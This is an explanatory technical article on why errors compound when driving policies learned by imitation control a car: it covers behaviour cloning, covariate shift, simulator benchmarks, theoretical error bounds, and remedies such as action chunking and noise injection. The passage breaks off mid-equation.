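# Compounding errors in imitation-learned driving policies: why collisions and off-road drift grow over long horizons

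## Learning to drive by imitation, and what changes when the model drives

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of someone who does a task well. For driving, the recordings are logs from human-driven cars, which contain camera images, speed, position, and the path the car took next. A neural network learns to produce that path from the earlier images and measurements. Nobody has to write rules for merging or giving way, because the logs contain examples of both.

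The method has a weakness that appears only when the model drives by itself. Each small error the model makes puts the car somewhere slightly different from where a human driver would have put it. This changes the next camera image, and the model has to plan from that position. Over a long drive, the errors can build up until the car hits something or leaves the road. The problem had already appeared in ALVINN, a network that steered a van in 1989, and later theory put bounds on how fast the errors can grow with the length of the drive.

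### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

Researchers call the learned model a *policy*. It turns what the car observes into a steering and speed command or a short planned path. The policy copies an *expert*, which is either a human driver in recorded data or a program driving in a simulator.

One example is the policy that Gao, Liu and colleagues built in *Lao Siji* (2026) from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance model. It receives eight pairs of front-camera frames spaced 0.2 s apart, which cover roughly the last second and a half. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration, its last four poses (a pose is a position plus a heading), a turn command, and up to 40 points along the route, from 6 m behind the car to 72 m ahead. It outputs eight future poses covering the next 4 s and an estimate of the vehicle ahead. A layer of ordinary code then sets the speed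 along the planned path, and a controller works out the steering and braking. The whole process repeats every 0.1 s, so the car follows only the first 0.1 s of each 4 s plan.

Other policies add more cameras or lidar (laser range measurements). Nearly all of them take in some record of the car's own recent motion, whether video, past poses or just current speed. That part of the input changes once the policy is in control, because it then reflects the policy's own driving instead of a human's.

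The same kind of model can also control all the traffic in a simulator. Developers of self-driving cars want simulated road users that behave like real ones and react to each other, and imitating logged traffic is the obvious way to get them. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic model that takes no camera images, only a road map and the recent positions and headings of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, and outputs the next 2 s of motion for each of them. The simulator carries out the first 0.5 s, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. Unlike when a model drives a single car, each agent's input includes the model-generated motion of its neighbours, so if one agent swerves oddly, the others respond to it.

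### The behaviour cloning loss

*Behaviour cloning* is imitation by ordinary supervised learning. Write $h_t$ for the recorded history up to step $t$ (images, past poses, map, route) and $a_t$ for what the expert did next. The policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to that action. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded drives}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

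Hwang and colleagues write the loss in terms of the scene's next state instead of the action, which is much the same because the road users' actions move them to that state.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) derives the formula from maximum likelihood, which looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability of all the recorded actions is the product of their probabilities at each step. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and negating the sum gives a loss to minimize. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave probability 0.9 to the action the human took, and about 2.3 if it gave that action probability 0.1.

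Steering angles and positions are continuous, and there the loss usually takes a more familiar form. Suppose the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a predicted action $\mu_\theta(h_t)$. Then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \frac{\lVert a_t - \mu_\theta(h_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

so maximum likelihood is the same as least squares. (Lao Siji's imitation loss is a close relative, a Huber loss on the position and heading of the eight planned poses. It is quadratic for small misses and linear for large ones.)

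This loss is an average over histories that occur in the recordings, so a situation that no human driver got into has zero weight, and the policy's output there depends on how the network extrapolates. Each term scores one step, and the next term uses the next recorded history regardless of what the policy predicted. If the policy predicts a drift to the left at step 10, it still starts step 11 from the middle of the lane, because that is where the human was. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing.

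### The one change at run time

When the policy drives, nothing inside it changes. The weights are the same and so is the calculation. What changes is the history:

$$\text{training: } \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad\qquad \text{driving: } \hat a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \hat h_t).$$

The hat on $\hat h_t$ marks a history that starts with the data recorded before the handover and then fills with the results of the policy's own outputs. Such a run is called a *rollout*, and its length $T$, in decision steps or seconds, is the *horizon*.

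When a model drives, the recorded human data in its input can run out quickly. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with two planners that use no cameras. The gap between them grew substantially when the planners had to drive, even over the same short horizon. The paper's explanation is that the human driver's true speed and motion are available only for the first planning step. After that, each planner works from measurements of its own driving.

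If a policy matched the expert's choices exactly at every history, its rollouts would be statistically identical to the recordings and the change would be harmless. Real policies always make some first error, for reasons Santana lists: the network may be too small to represent the expert's behavior, the data are finite, sensors are noisy, commands arrive late, and the demonstrations themselves contain overshoots and hesitations.

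### Three decisions

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in the middle of a straight lane. Its policy makes a decision every half second, so the car covers 5 m between decisions.

At the first decision, the whole history comes from a recording of a human driver who kept to the middle of the lane. The correct output is to drive straight, but the policy's plan bends very slightly left. After 5 m, the car points 1° left of the lane direction and sits about 4 cm off centre, which is too little for a passenger to notice.

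At the second decision, the newest camera frame shows the lane from 4 cm left of centre and rotated by a degree, and the past poses curve slightly left. A human would steer back. But the training data contain few examples of a car in this position on a straight road, and in many of the recordings where the recent poses curve left, the human was following a bend or changing lanes. The policy holds its heading, and after another 5 m the car is 13 cm off centre.

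By the third decision, the history shows steady leftward travel, which is even rarer in recordings of straight lanes. The policy turns another degree to the left when it should have corrected more strongly to the right. The car ends up 26 cm off centre, pointing 2° too far left.

If we instead score the same policy on the recorded drive, it receives the human's history at the second and third decisions, with the car centred and straight. It may well repeat its 4 cm error each time. The test then records three errors of 4 cm and never puts the policy in the situation where it turned the wrong way.

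Nothing forced this outcome. If the policy had steered back at the second decision, the whole episode would have been a wobble.

### Covariate shift, compounding error and plain error

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it drives. Let $d_E$ be the distribution of histories in the expert's recordings, $d_\pi$ the distribution in the policy's own rollouts, and $\varepsilon(h)$ the policy's average error at history $h$. Training reduces $\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_E}[\varepsilon(h)]$, but the average error when the policy drives is $\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\pi}[\varepsilon(h)]$, which can be much larger.

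*Compounding error* is error that grows during a rollout because earlier errors lead the policy into states where it errs more. It occurs only when there is covariate shift and the policy does worse in the new states.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured something close to this on turns at junctions. They checked whether the point 2 s ahead on the plan from an open-source planner, py123d_garage, stayed within a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path. The plan left the corridor on 2–3% of frames when it started from recorded poses inside the junction, and on 12% when the planner drove on from its own states. A test on recorded states cannot show this kind of gap. Some of the increase probably isn't due to worse planning, since a plan that starts half a metre off the human's path is already closer to the corridor's edge.

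Covariate shift does not always lead to compounding errors. In the same study, the researchers released cars 25 m before a junction with the heading set 3° off, and the policies had corrected this by the time they were 10 m from the entry. But in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a pure imitation policy at comma.ai that did not recover from its mistakes and drifted slowly away from the desired path. They concluded that the policy has to train on the consequences of its own driving.

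Other errors do not feed back into later ones. A policy may miss a stop sign behind a branch even when the car is exactly where the human driver's was, and a test on the recorded frame would expose the failure. If a policy has a constant slight pull to the left but otherwise corrects well, the car settles a few centimetres off centre, and the error persists without growing. Failures that don't compound can still accumulate with distance, because longer drives contain more stop signs to miss. A collision forty seconds into a drive is therefore not by itself evidence of compounding.

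### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* scores each plan the policy makes from a recorded state, so the policy's errors never change its later inputs. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives and must continue from wherever its actions take it.

NAVSIM is the main open-loop test for camera-based planners. The policy receives one recorded moment, produces a 4 s plan, and gets no further input (*NAVSIM*, 2024). A simulated car then tracks that plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, safety margins and comfort. The designers accepted the lack of feedback so that they could test on real images at scale without rendering new ones.

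The second version of NAVSIM adds scenes in which the car is shifted or rotated (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). Sources disagree about how far this closes the loop. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it pseudo-closed-loop because the follow-up observations depend on how the policy behaved in the first stage. Gao and colleagues point out in *LaWanle* that the extra views are rendered in advance near the human's path, so the policy never receives a view that its own plan produced. Their objection seems more important for studying compounding error.

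*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (WOSAC, 2023) introduced the standard test for traffic models. A model starts from a recorded scene and simulates its road users for 8 s, and the score measures how realistic the result is compared with the log. The test is closed-loop but short. The traffic model of Hwang and colleagues, which ranks first on it for realism, replans only 16 times per rollout.

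Longer drives with camera input need a simulator that can produce an image from any position the car reaches. HUGSIM rebuilds logged scenes from many small coloured 3D blobs (a technique called Gaussian splatting), which a computer can redraw quickly from a new viewpoint. In *HUGSIM*, by Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), the policy outputs waypoints, a controller converts them into commands, the simulator moves the car and the other vehicles, and the policy gets fresh images from the new position. AlpaSim, which NVIDIA develops, and Odyssey work on the same principle. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) justifies the extra effort by arguing that open-loop evaluation misses compounding effects.

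| Test | What the model does | Length | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | plans once from a recorded moment | 4 s | replay the log |
| WOSAC | moves the road users in a recorded scene | 8 s | under the model's control |
| AlpaSim | drives one car through 433 clips | 20 s | replay the log |
| HUGSIM | drives one car through 436 scenarios | up to 100 s | often include scripted vehicles, some steered to hit the car |
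| Odyssey | drives one car along 100 city routes | up to 100 s | replay the log |

The sizes and lengths for the last three are for the versions Gao and colleagues ran for *LaWanle*. In AlpaSim and Odyssey, only the tested car runs in closed loop. The other vehicles repeat their recorded paths without reacting, so a cautious policy on AlpaSim often gets hit from behind.

A driving policy can outscore another on one test and lose to it on a different one. In Gao and colleagues' comparison for *Lao Siji*, DrivoR had the best score on the first version of NAVSIM, 93.7 out of 100, against 88.6 for py123d_garage. On AlpaSim, where a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route, DrivoR averaged 0.349 out of 1 and py123d_garage 0.774. Part of this difference may be due to images that looked unfamiliar to DrivoR, which, unlike py123d_garage, had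 not trained in AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

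## How fast errors can grow with the length of the drive

Suppose a policy picks a different action from the expert in one of every thousand recorded states. At ten decisions a second, it would average 0.6 mistakes in a minute of driving if no mistake affected later ones. In a standard example where mistakes do affect later ones, the same error rate leads to about 126 mistakes in that minute. Theorists have studied this gap since at least 2006. Their results range from no penalty for a long drive to a penalty that grows exponentially with its length, depending on what they assume about the expert, the actions and the vehicle.

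### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the horizon. Give each step a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step the car spends outside its lane. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total over $T$ steps when the policy $\pi$ drives, and $J(\pi^*)$ the same for the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own drives. Behaviour cloning tries to make this error small. The bound is

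$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The derivation compares two identical cars that start from the same spot and meet the same traffic, one driven by the expert and the other by the policy. As long as the policy picks the expert's action, both cars stay in the same state, so the policy's first disagreement must happen in a state that the expert also reached. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a disagreement in the expert's state at step $t$, the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. The $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ is their average.

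After that first disagreement, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers, and a low training error guarantees nothing there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over all the steps where the first disagreement can come gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

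One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps left to pay for it.

No smaller bound holds for every problem. Suppose the policy makes all its errors at its first decision, a fork in the road, and no recording covers the wrong branch. If its error rate averages $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, it takes the wrong branch with probability $T\varepsilon$. If each step on that branch has a cost of 1, the policy's total cost is $T$ when it takes the wrong branch and otherwise equals the expert's, so its expected cost is $(1-T\varepsilon)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives this same total for an example from the 2010 paper.

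The bound depends on how the costs add up. If a drive has cost 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the total can't exceed 1, however early the first mistake comes, and the same argument gives $T\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$. So the time a car spends in trouble can grow quadratically with the length of the drive, while the share of drives that end in a crash exceeds the expert's share by at most $T\varepsilon$.

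### Kääriäinen's example

Kääriäinen found quadratic growth in sequence prediction before Ross and Bagnell did. In the 2006 example, which Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each symbol from the one before. During training, the model always receives the correct previous symbol, and it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. At test time, it receives its own last prediction.

A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 shows what happens. The right rule is to output the opposite of the previous symbol. If the model fails to switch once, it is out of step, and from then on every correct use of the rule produces a wrong symbol. Only a second failure puts it back in step. (The course notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) contain a game with two buttons that has the same trap.)

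Let $p_t$ be the chance that the model is out of step after $t$ predictions. It gets there either by staying out of step or by slipping out, so

$$p_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0,$$

which has the solution $p_t = \tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$. Summing over $T$ steps gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12.$$

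With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten steps a second, the numbers are:

| Length of run | Steps | Mistakes if errors did not feed back | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 80 | 0.08 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 60 s | 600 | 0.6 | 126 | 360 |
| 10 min | 6,000 | 6 | about 2,750 | 36,000 |

Lengthening the run from 8 to 60 seconds, a factor of 7.5, multiplies the mistakes by 41. For short runs the count is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Growth can't stay quadratic, because a model can't make more mistakes than predictions. In a long run this model is eventually wrong about half the time, and the mistakes then grow in proportion to the length. At ten minutes the quadratic bound is six times the number of steps, so it no longer limits the count.

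This model cannot detect that it is out of step, but a camera image shows a car's offset from the lane centre. Whether a driving policy uses that information depends on its training.

### What recoverability changes

The quadratic bound allows one mistake to spoil the whole rest of the drive. Ross and colleagues replaced that worst case with a number $u$, which measures *recoverability*: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. They also measured the policy's error in a different place. Write $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches. Then

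$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

The proof compares drives with different handover times. Let $J_t$ be the expected cost when the policy drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost, $J_T$ is the policy's, and

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t - J_{t-1}\right).$$

The two drives compared in each difference are identical up to step $t$, where the policy acts in one and the expert acts in the other. The expert drives both cars from then on. The difference is zero if the two actions agree and at most $u$ if they disagree. So each term is at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement at step $t$ in the states the policy itself reaches, and those chances add up to $T\varepsilon_\pi$ over the whole drive.

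Suppose a human needs at most two seconds to bring a car back to the lane centre after any single bad steering command. At ten steps a second and a cost of at most 1 per step, $u$ is no more than about 20. The extra cost of a policy with $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.001$ is then at most 12 over a minute and at most 120 over ten minutes. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic, which gives 360 for the one-minute drive.

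A small $u$ does not mean that a cloned policy will make few errors on the road, because $u$ describes what would happen if the expert took over, and on the road the expert doesn't. The guarantee for a purely cloned policy covers only $\varepsilon$, its error in the expert's states, and does not limit $\varepsilon_\pi$, its error in its own states. In Kääriäinen's example, an expert who took over would be right immediately, so $u = 1$ and all of the quadratic growth is in $\varepsilon_\pi$. The model makes 126 mistakes in 600 steps, so its error is 21% on its own history, compared with 0.1% on correct history.

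Linear growth therefore requires a task in which mistakes can be repaired and a policy that has learned to repair them. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to reduce $\varepsilon_\pi$ directly by having the expert label the states the policy reached.

### When a long horizon costs nothing

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the horizon drops out altogether. Their method is ordinary behaviour cloning with the likelihood-based loss given earlier, known as the log-loss. Let $n$ be the number of recorded drives, $R$ the largest possible total cost of a drive, and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies the learner chooses from. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

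$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$T$ does not appear in this formula. For the extra cost to be truly independent of the horizon, the following must hold:

- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The expert is one of the policies in $\Pi$, which means the network can reproduce it exactly. (Theorists call this realizability.)
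- The total cost of a drive stays below an $R$ that does not grow with $T$.
- $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$ either. This is typical when the policy uses the same weights at every step.
- The data are $n$ independent, complete drives by the expert, and training finds the policy with the lowest log-loss on them.

If the cost of each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$. If the policy also has separate weights for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the extra cost grows quadratically again.

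The proof bounds the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a whole drive, instead of the error at each step. This chance is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two drives are identical until the first disagreement, so covariate shift does not increase it. The extra cost is at most $R$ times this chance. Minimising the log-loss is maximum-likelihood estimation over whole drives, and with $n$ expert drives it reduces the chance of any disagreement to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long each drive is. The older analysis applied the bound $\log|\Pi|/n$ to the error per step, so it had to multiply by $T$ to cover the whole drive.

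Foster and colleagues also analyzed cases where some of the conditions fail. If the expert is random, the extra cost shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there are also costs at every step, the learner may need a number of drives proportional to $T^2$, and access to the expert during training can't remove this requirement in general. If no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert, the result depends on how one measures the mismatch. A small mismatch per step can again introduce a factor of $T$. The bound doesn't depend on $T$ if the distributions of whole drives differ only slightly, but for a policy that is slightly wrong at every step, that difference usually grows with the length of the drive.

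In experiments, the researchers gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so an exact copy was possible. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. The imitator's shortfall relative to the expert barely changed for the walker and shrank slightly for Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

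Foster and colleagues also tested a toy driving task. A car moves forward one cell per step on a grid, and the policy either stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right to avoid obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. In this task, the shortfall grew slightly with the horizon. They attribute this growth to longer tasks requiring a more complex policy, and the weights of their expert network were somewhat larger for longer horizons. The shortfall grew more clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the required complexity rises faster.

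Like them, I would not conclude from this that compounding error is a myth. They expect instabilities in practice and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain them.

### Steering is continuous

In all the results so far, any action that differs from the expert's counts as a disagreement. That makes sense for moves on a grid but not for steering angles, where 2.00° and 2.01° would count as different actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees $n$ exact samples of an unknown curve whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the curve to within about $1/n$, but the chance that it matches a new point exactly is zero. So $\varepsilon$ equals 1, and $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless as a bound. Rounding the angles to a grid makes $\varepsilon$ meaningful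 again, but the rounding errors can also compound.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured errors by their size and asked how much they grow during a rollout. They made the problem look as easy as possible. The next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is also *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of any disturbance fades. For two runs with different starting states and actions,

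$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\,\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

They required this both for the system alone and for the system with the expert in control.

Even so, errors can explode. The researchers constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small value $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks with the number of demonstrations $n$. But for any algorithm that produces a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family leads to an extra cost of at least

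$$C_2\,\min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

A simple policy here is one that uses only the current state, has a smooth average action, and adds the same randomness (or none) in every state. $L$ limits how steeply the average action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply it curves. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps, reaching about 50 after 80 steps, and the growth continues until it reaches the ceiling on the right.

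A better training algorithm doesn't help, because the result covers every method that learns from the expert's data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without further trials. If the system is stable only while the expert controls it, the factor becomes $2^T$ and applies to every policy, including those with memory or complex randomness.

### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

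The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations but that need opposite corrections. With one choice of constants, the state has two coordinates, $y$ and $z$, and the systems are

$$\text{A:}\quad y' = 1.25\,y + 0.375\,z + a_y, \qquad z' = -0.375\,y + 0.5\,z + a_z,$$

$$\text{B:}\quad y' = -0.9375\,y + 0.375\,z + a_y, \qquad z' = 0.5\,z + a_z.$$

Both settle to zero if nobody does anything. In A, $y$ would grow by itself, but its coupling with $z$ pulls it back.

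The recordings near the origin contain only states with $y = 0$. In these states, the experts for A and B both choose $a_y = -0.375\,z$ and $a_z = 0$, which keeps $y$ at zero, so their demonstrations are identical. A smooth policy that copies them must choose approximately $a_y = k\,y - 0.375\,z$, and the data contain no information about $k$. Copying the second term also cancels the coupling that kept A stable. The dynamics of $y$ are then $y' = (1.25+k)\,y$ in system A and $y' = (k-0.9375)\,y$ in system B.

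| Choice of $k$ | Factor on $y$ per step in A | Factor on $y$ per step in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (expert for A) | 0 | −2.19 |
| 0.9375 (expert for B) | 2.19 | 0 |
| −0.156 (halfway) | 1.09 | −1.09 |

No $k$ brings both factors below 1 in size. Even the best compromise lets $y$ grow by 9% a step.

Something must also push $y$ away from 0 in the first place, so Simchowitz and colleagues added a second region of starting states, where the expert follows a curve that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many samples. The small error there moves $y$ off zero, and the wrong $k$ amplifies the deviation. A policy that did nothing would have been safe, but it would not have matched the demonstrations.

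The argument depends on the learning algorithm lacking the information to identify which system it controls. With that information, the algorithm could be restricted to policies that stabilise the system. The paper also proves that when the learned policy and the system together are exponentially stable, the extra cost is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, with no exponential factor. This result requires the combination of the vehicle and the learned policy to be stable, which a stable vehicle and a stable expert do not guarantee.

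To test the construction, the researchers trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations from a four-dimensional version and ran them for up to 32 steps. The expert always stays at zero in one direction, so they measured how far each policy strayed from zero in that direction. With ordinary behaviour cloning and squared loss, the deviation grew strongly over the run. It also grew during training, even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy. The system was designed to be hard, so the experiment confirms that the mechanism is real but doesn't show how common it is.

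### Spread-out data, randomness and action chunks

Several changes avoid the exponential result, each by removing one of its assumptions. The most direct is better data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction and the expert's control is stable, plain behaviour cloning of a smooth policy has an extra cost that grows at most linearly with $T$ for a given training error. This holds even for systems that are unstable without the expert. In the two-system example, demonstrations with $y$ slightly off zero would reveal the right $k$.

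Another is to use a less simple policy. Suppose $y' = s\rho y + a$, where $\rho > 1$ is known but the sign $s$ is not. A policy that alternates between $a = \rho y$ and $a = -\rho y$ cancels the deviation within two steps, whichever sign is right. Picking between them at random at each step also works. The chance that $y$ is still not zero after $t$ steps is $2^{-t}$, although in those rare cases the deviation has become very large. Neither method would be acceptable for steering a car.

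But the example suggests why *diffusion policies*, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, might reduce compounding errors. Their randomness can vary with the state, so the result for simple policies doesn't cover them. In the experiment above, a diffusion policy strayed less than ordinary behaviour cloning. The researchers call their evidence for this explanation preliminary.

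Diffusion policies did better still when they executed *action chunks*, sequences of four or eight actions predicted at once and carried out without new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this effect. If the system is exponentially stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant, independent of $T$, times the squared error on the expert's states.

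Executing actions in chunks limits error growth because a stable system damps disturbances while the policy isn't reacting to them. A policy that reacts at every step can feed its own error back before it has faded. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants of the system. The theorem also requires each chunk to be the actions some policy would take in some stable model of the system, though the model need not be accurate.

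The theorem's guarantee depends on how many actions the policy *executes* before replanning, not how many it predicts. Lao Siji replans every 0.1 s, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

It is not certain why chunks help in practice. A popular explanation is that the policy makes fewer decisions, which shortens the horizon. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies that decide at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. These delayed policies did at least as well as chunked ones on 90 simulated robot tasks, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunks help.

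### Adding noise while the expert acts

Chunks don't help if the system drifts away when left alone. For that case, Zhang and colleagues analysed adding random disturbances to some of the demonstrations. The disturbance shifts each of the expert's actions slightly before the system executes it, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. The policy trains on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs.

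Their theorem requires smooth dynamics and policies, and a system that is stable under the expert's control. With half the runs disturbed and noise of size $\sigma$, small enough for the smoothness of the problem, the squared deviation is at most of order

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times (\text{squared error on the mixed data}).$$

The error grows linearly in $T$ instead of exponentially, and the expert only has to provide data once. Under a further condition on how the policy's errors are distributed, even the factor $T$ becomes negligible once the training error is small enough. An earlier version of the paper (2025) suggests that some dependence on $T$ may be unavoidable in general, because a good fit to the demonstrations guarantees agreement with the expert only near the expert's path.

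A policy's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through actions, so they push the state in the same directions. The noise spreads the data most in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so it doesn't need to cover every possible state.

The recorded label must be the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, large noise with clean labels improved the policy, while training on the disturbed labels ruined it. Some undisturbed runs are also necessary, because noise shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one. With disturbed runs alone, the policy can keep an error of order $\sigma^4$ however much data it is trained on. The HalfCheetah experiments also confirmed the limits of chunks. The runner is unstable without feedback, and executing longer chunks made performance much worse.

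### Which assumptions fit a car

Some of the assumptions fit driving well. A driving network uses the same weights at every step, and the share of drives that end in a crash can't exceed 1. Human drivers keep correcting towards the lane centre, so the car is roughly stable under their control.

The conditions for a horizon-free guarantee are harder to meet. Two people will take the same bend differently, and so will one person on different days. The human also sees and knows things that the policy's inputs leave out, so the network may be unable to represent an exact copy of the human's policy. And because steering is continuous, the policy has almost no chance of matching the human exactly. The figure of 126 mistakes a minute therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real car.

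Recoverability depends on where the car is. A human can easily correct a 20 cm drift in the middle of an empty lane, but the same drift next to a concrete barrier may end in a crash, which nobody can undo. Because $u$ is the worst case over all the states the policy reaches, a single such state makes $u$ as large as the rest of the drive. For most of a normal drive, however, one bad command adds little cost, and the linear bound is the better description, provided the policy has learned to correct itself.

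Cars also lack the kind of stability that the theorem on action chunks requires. If the car points slightly to the left and the driver holds the wheel straight, it keeps moving left. That puts driving closer to the harder case, in which only the expert's control provides stability. But the proofs rely on a learner that doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and engineers understand well how steering changes a car's direction. They know less about how a network will respond to a camera image from an unfamiliar position.

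Exponential growth can also take a car out of its lane quickly. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. An offset of 4 cm that grew by 5% per step would reach 0.8 m in about 61 steps, or six seconds at ten steps a second. The policies that straightened out before the junction evidently don't behave like this near the lane centre, but comma.ai's drifting policy shows that copying human drivers doesn't automatically produce such self-correction.

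## How a small heading error takes a car off the road

The car in the three-decision example ended up pointing 2° away from the lane direction. At 10 m/s, this error moves the car sideways at 10 × sin 2° ≈ 0.35 m/s. If the policy doesn't correct it, a car that starts in the lane centre with 0.8 m to spare on each side reaches the lane line after 2.3 seconds, or 23 m. A faster car reaches the line sooner, but over the same distance.

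A steering error is worse if it persists, because the heading error then keeps growing. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle a car follows. With a curvature error of 0.001 per metre, a car that should go straight follows a circle with a radius of 1 km. If the front and rear axles are 3 m apart, that is an error of only 0.17° at the front wheels. At speed $v$ with curvature error $\delta$, the heading error after $t$ seconds is $v\delta t$ radians, and the sideways speed is $v$ times that. Adding up the sideways motion gives

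$$e(t) = \tfrac12 v^2\delta t^2 = 0.05\,t^2 \text{ metres at 10 m/s}.$$

The car is 20 cm off centre after two seconds and reaches the line after four, having travelled 40 m. That distance is again the same at any speed, so at 30 m/s the car reaches the line in 1.3 seconds.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used this calculation to set a limit for small steering networks in the CARLA simulator. Their car was 2.16 m wide including mirrors, which left 67 cm on each side of a 3.5 m lane. At 8.9 m/s, a constant error of 0.84° at the wheels uses up that margin in 1.85 seconds. At first they judged each network by its worst frame, but this rejected policies that drove cleanly, because a brief steering error matters less than a smaller one that stays in the same direction. They then averaged the steering deviation along the whole road, so that deviations in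 opposite directions cancelled, as they largely do in the car's path.

### Adding the policy's correction

Nothing has steered the car back so far. To include correction, let $e$ be the car's offset from the nearest point on the path it should follow, and $\psi$ its heading error there. (*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) uses the same coordinates.) For small angles,

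$$e' = v\,\psi, \qquad \psi' = v\,(\kappa - \kappa_{\text{path}}),$$

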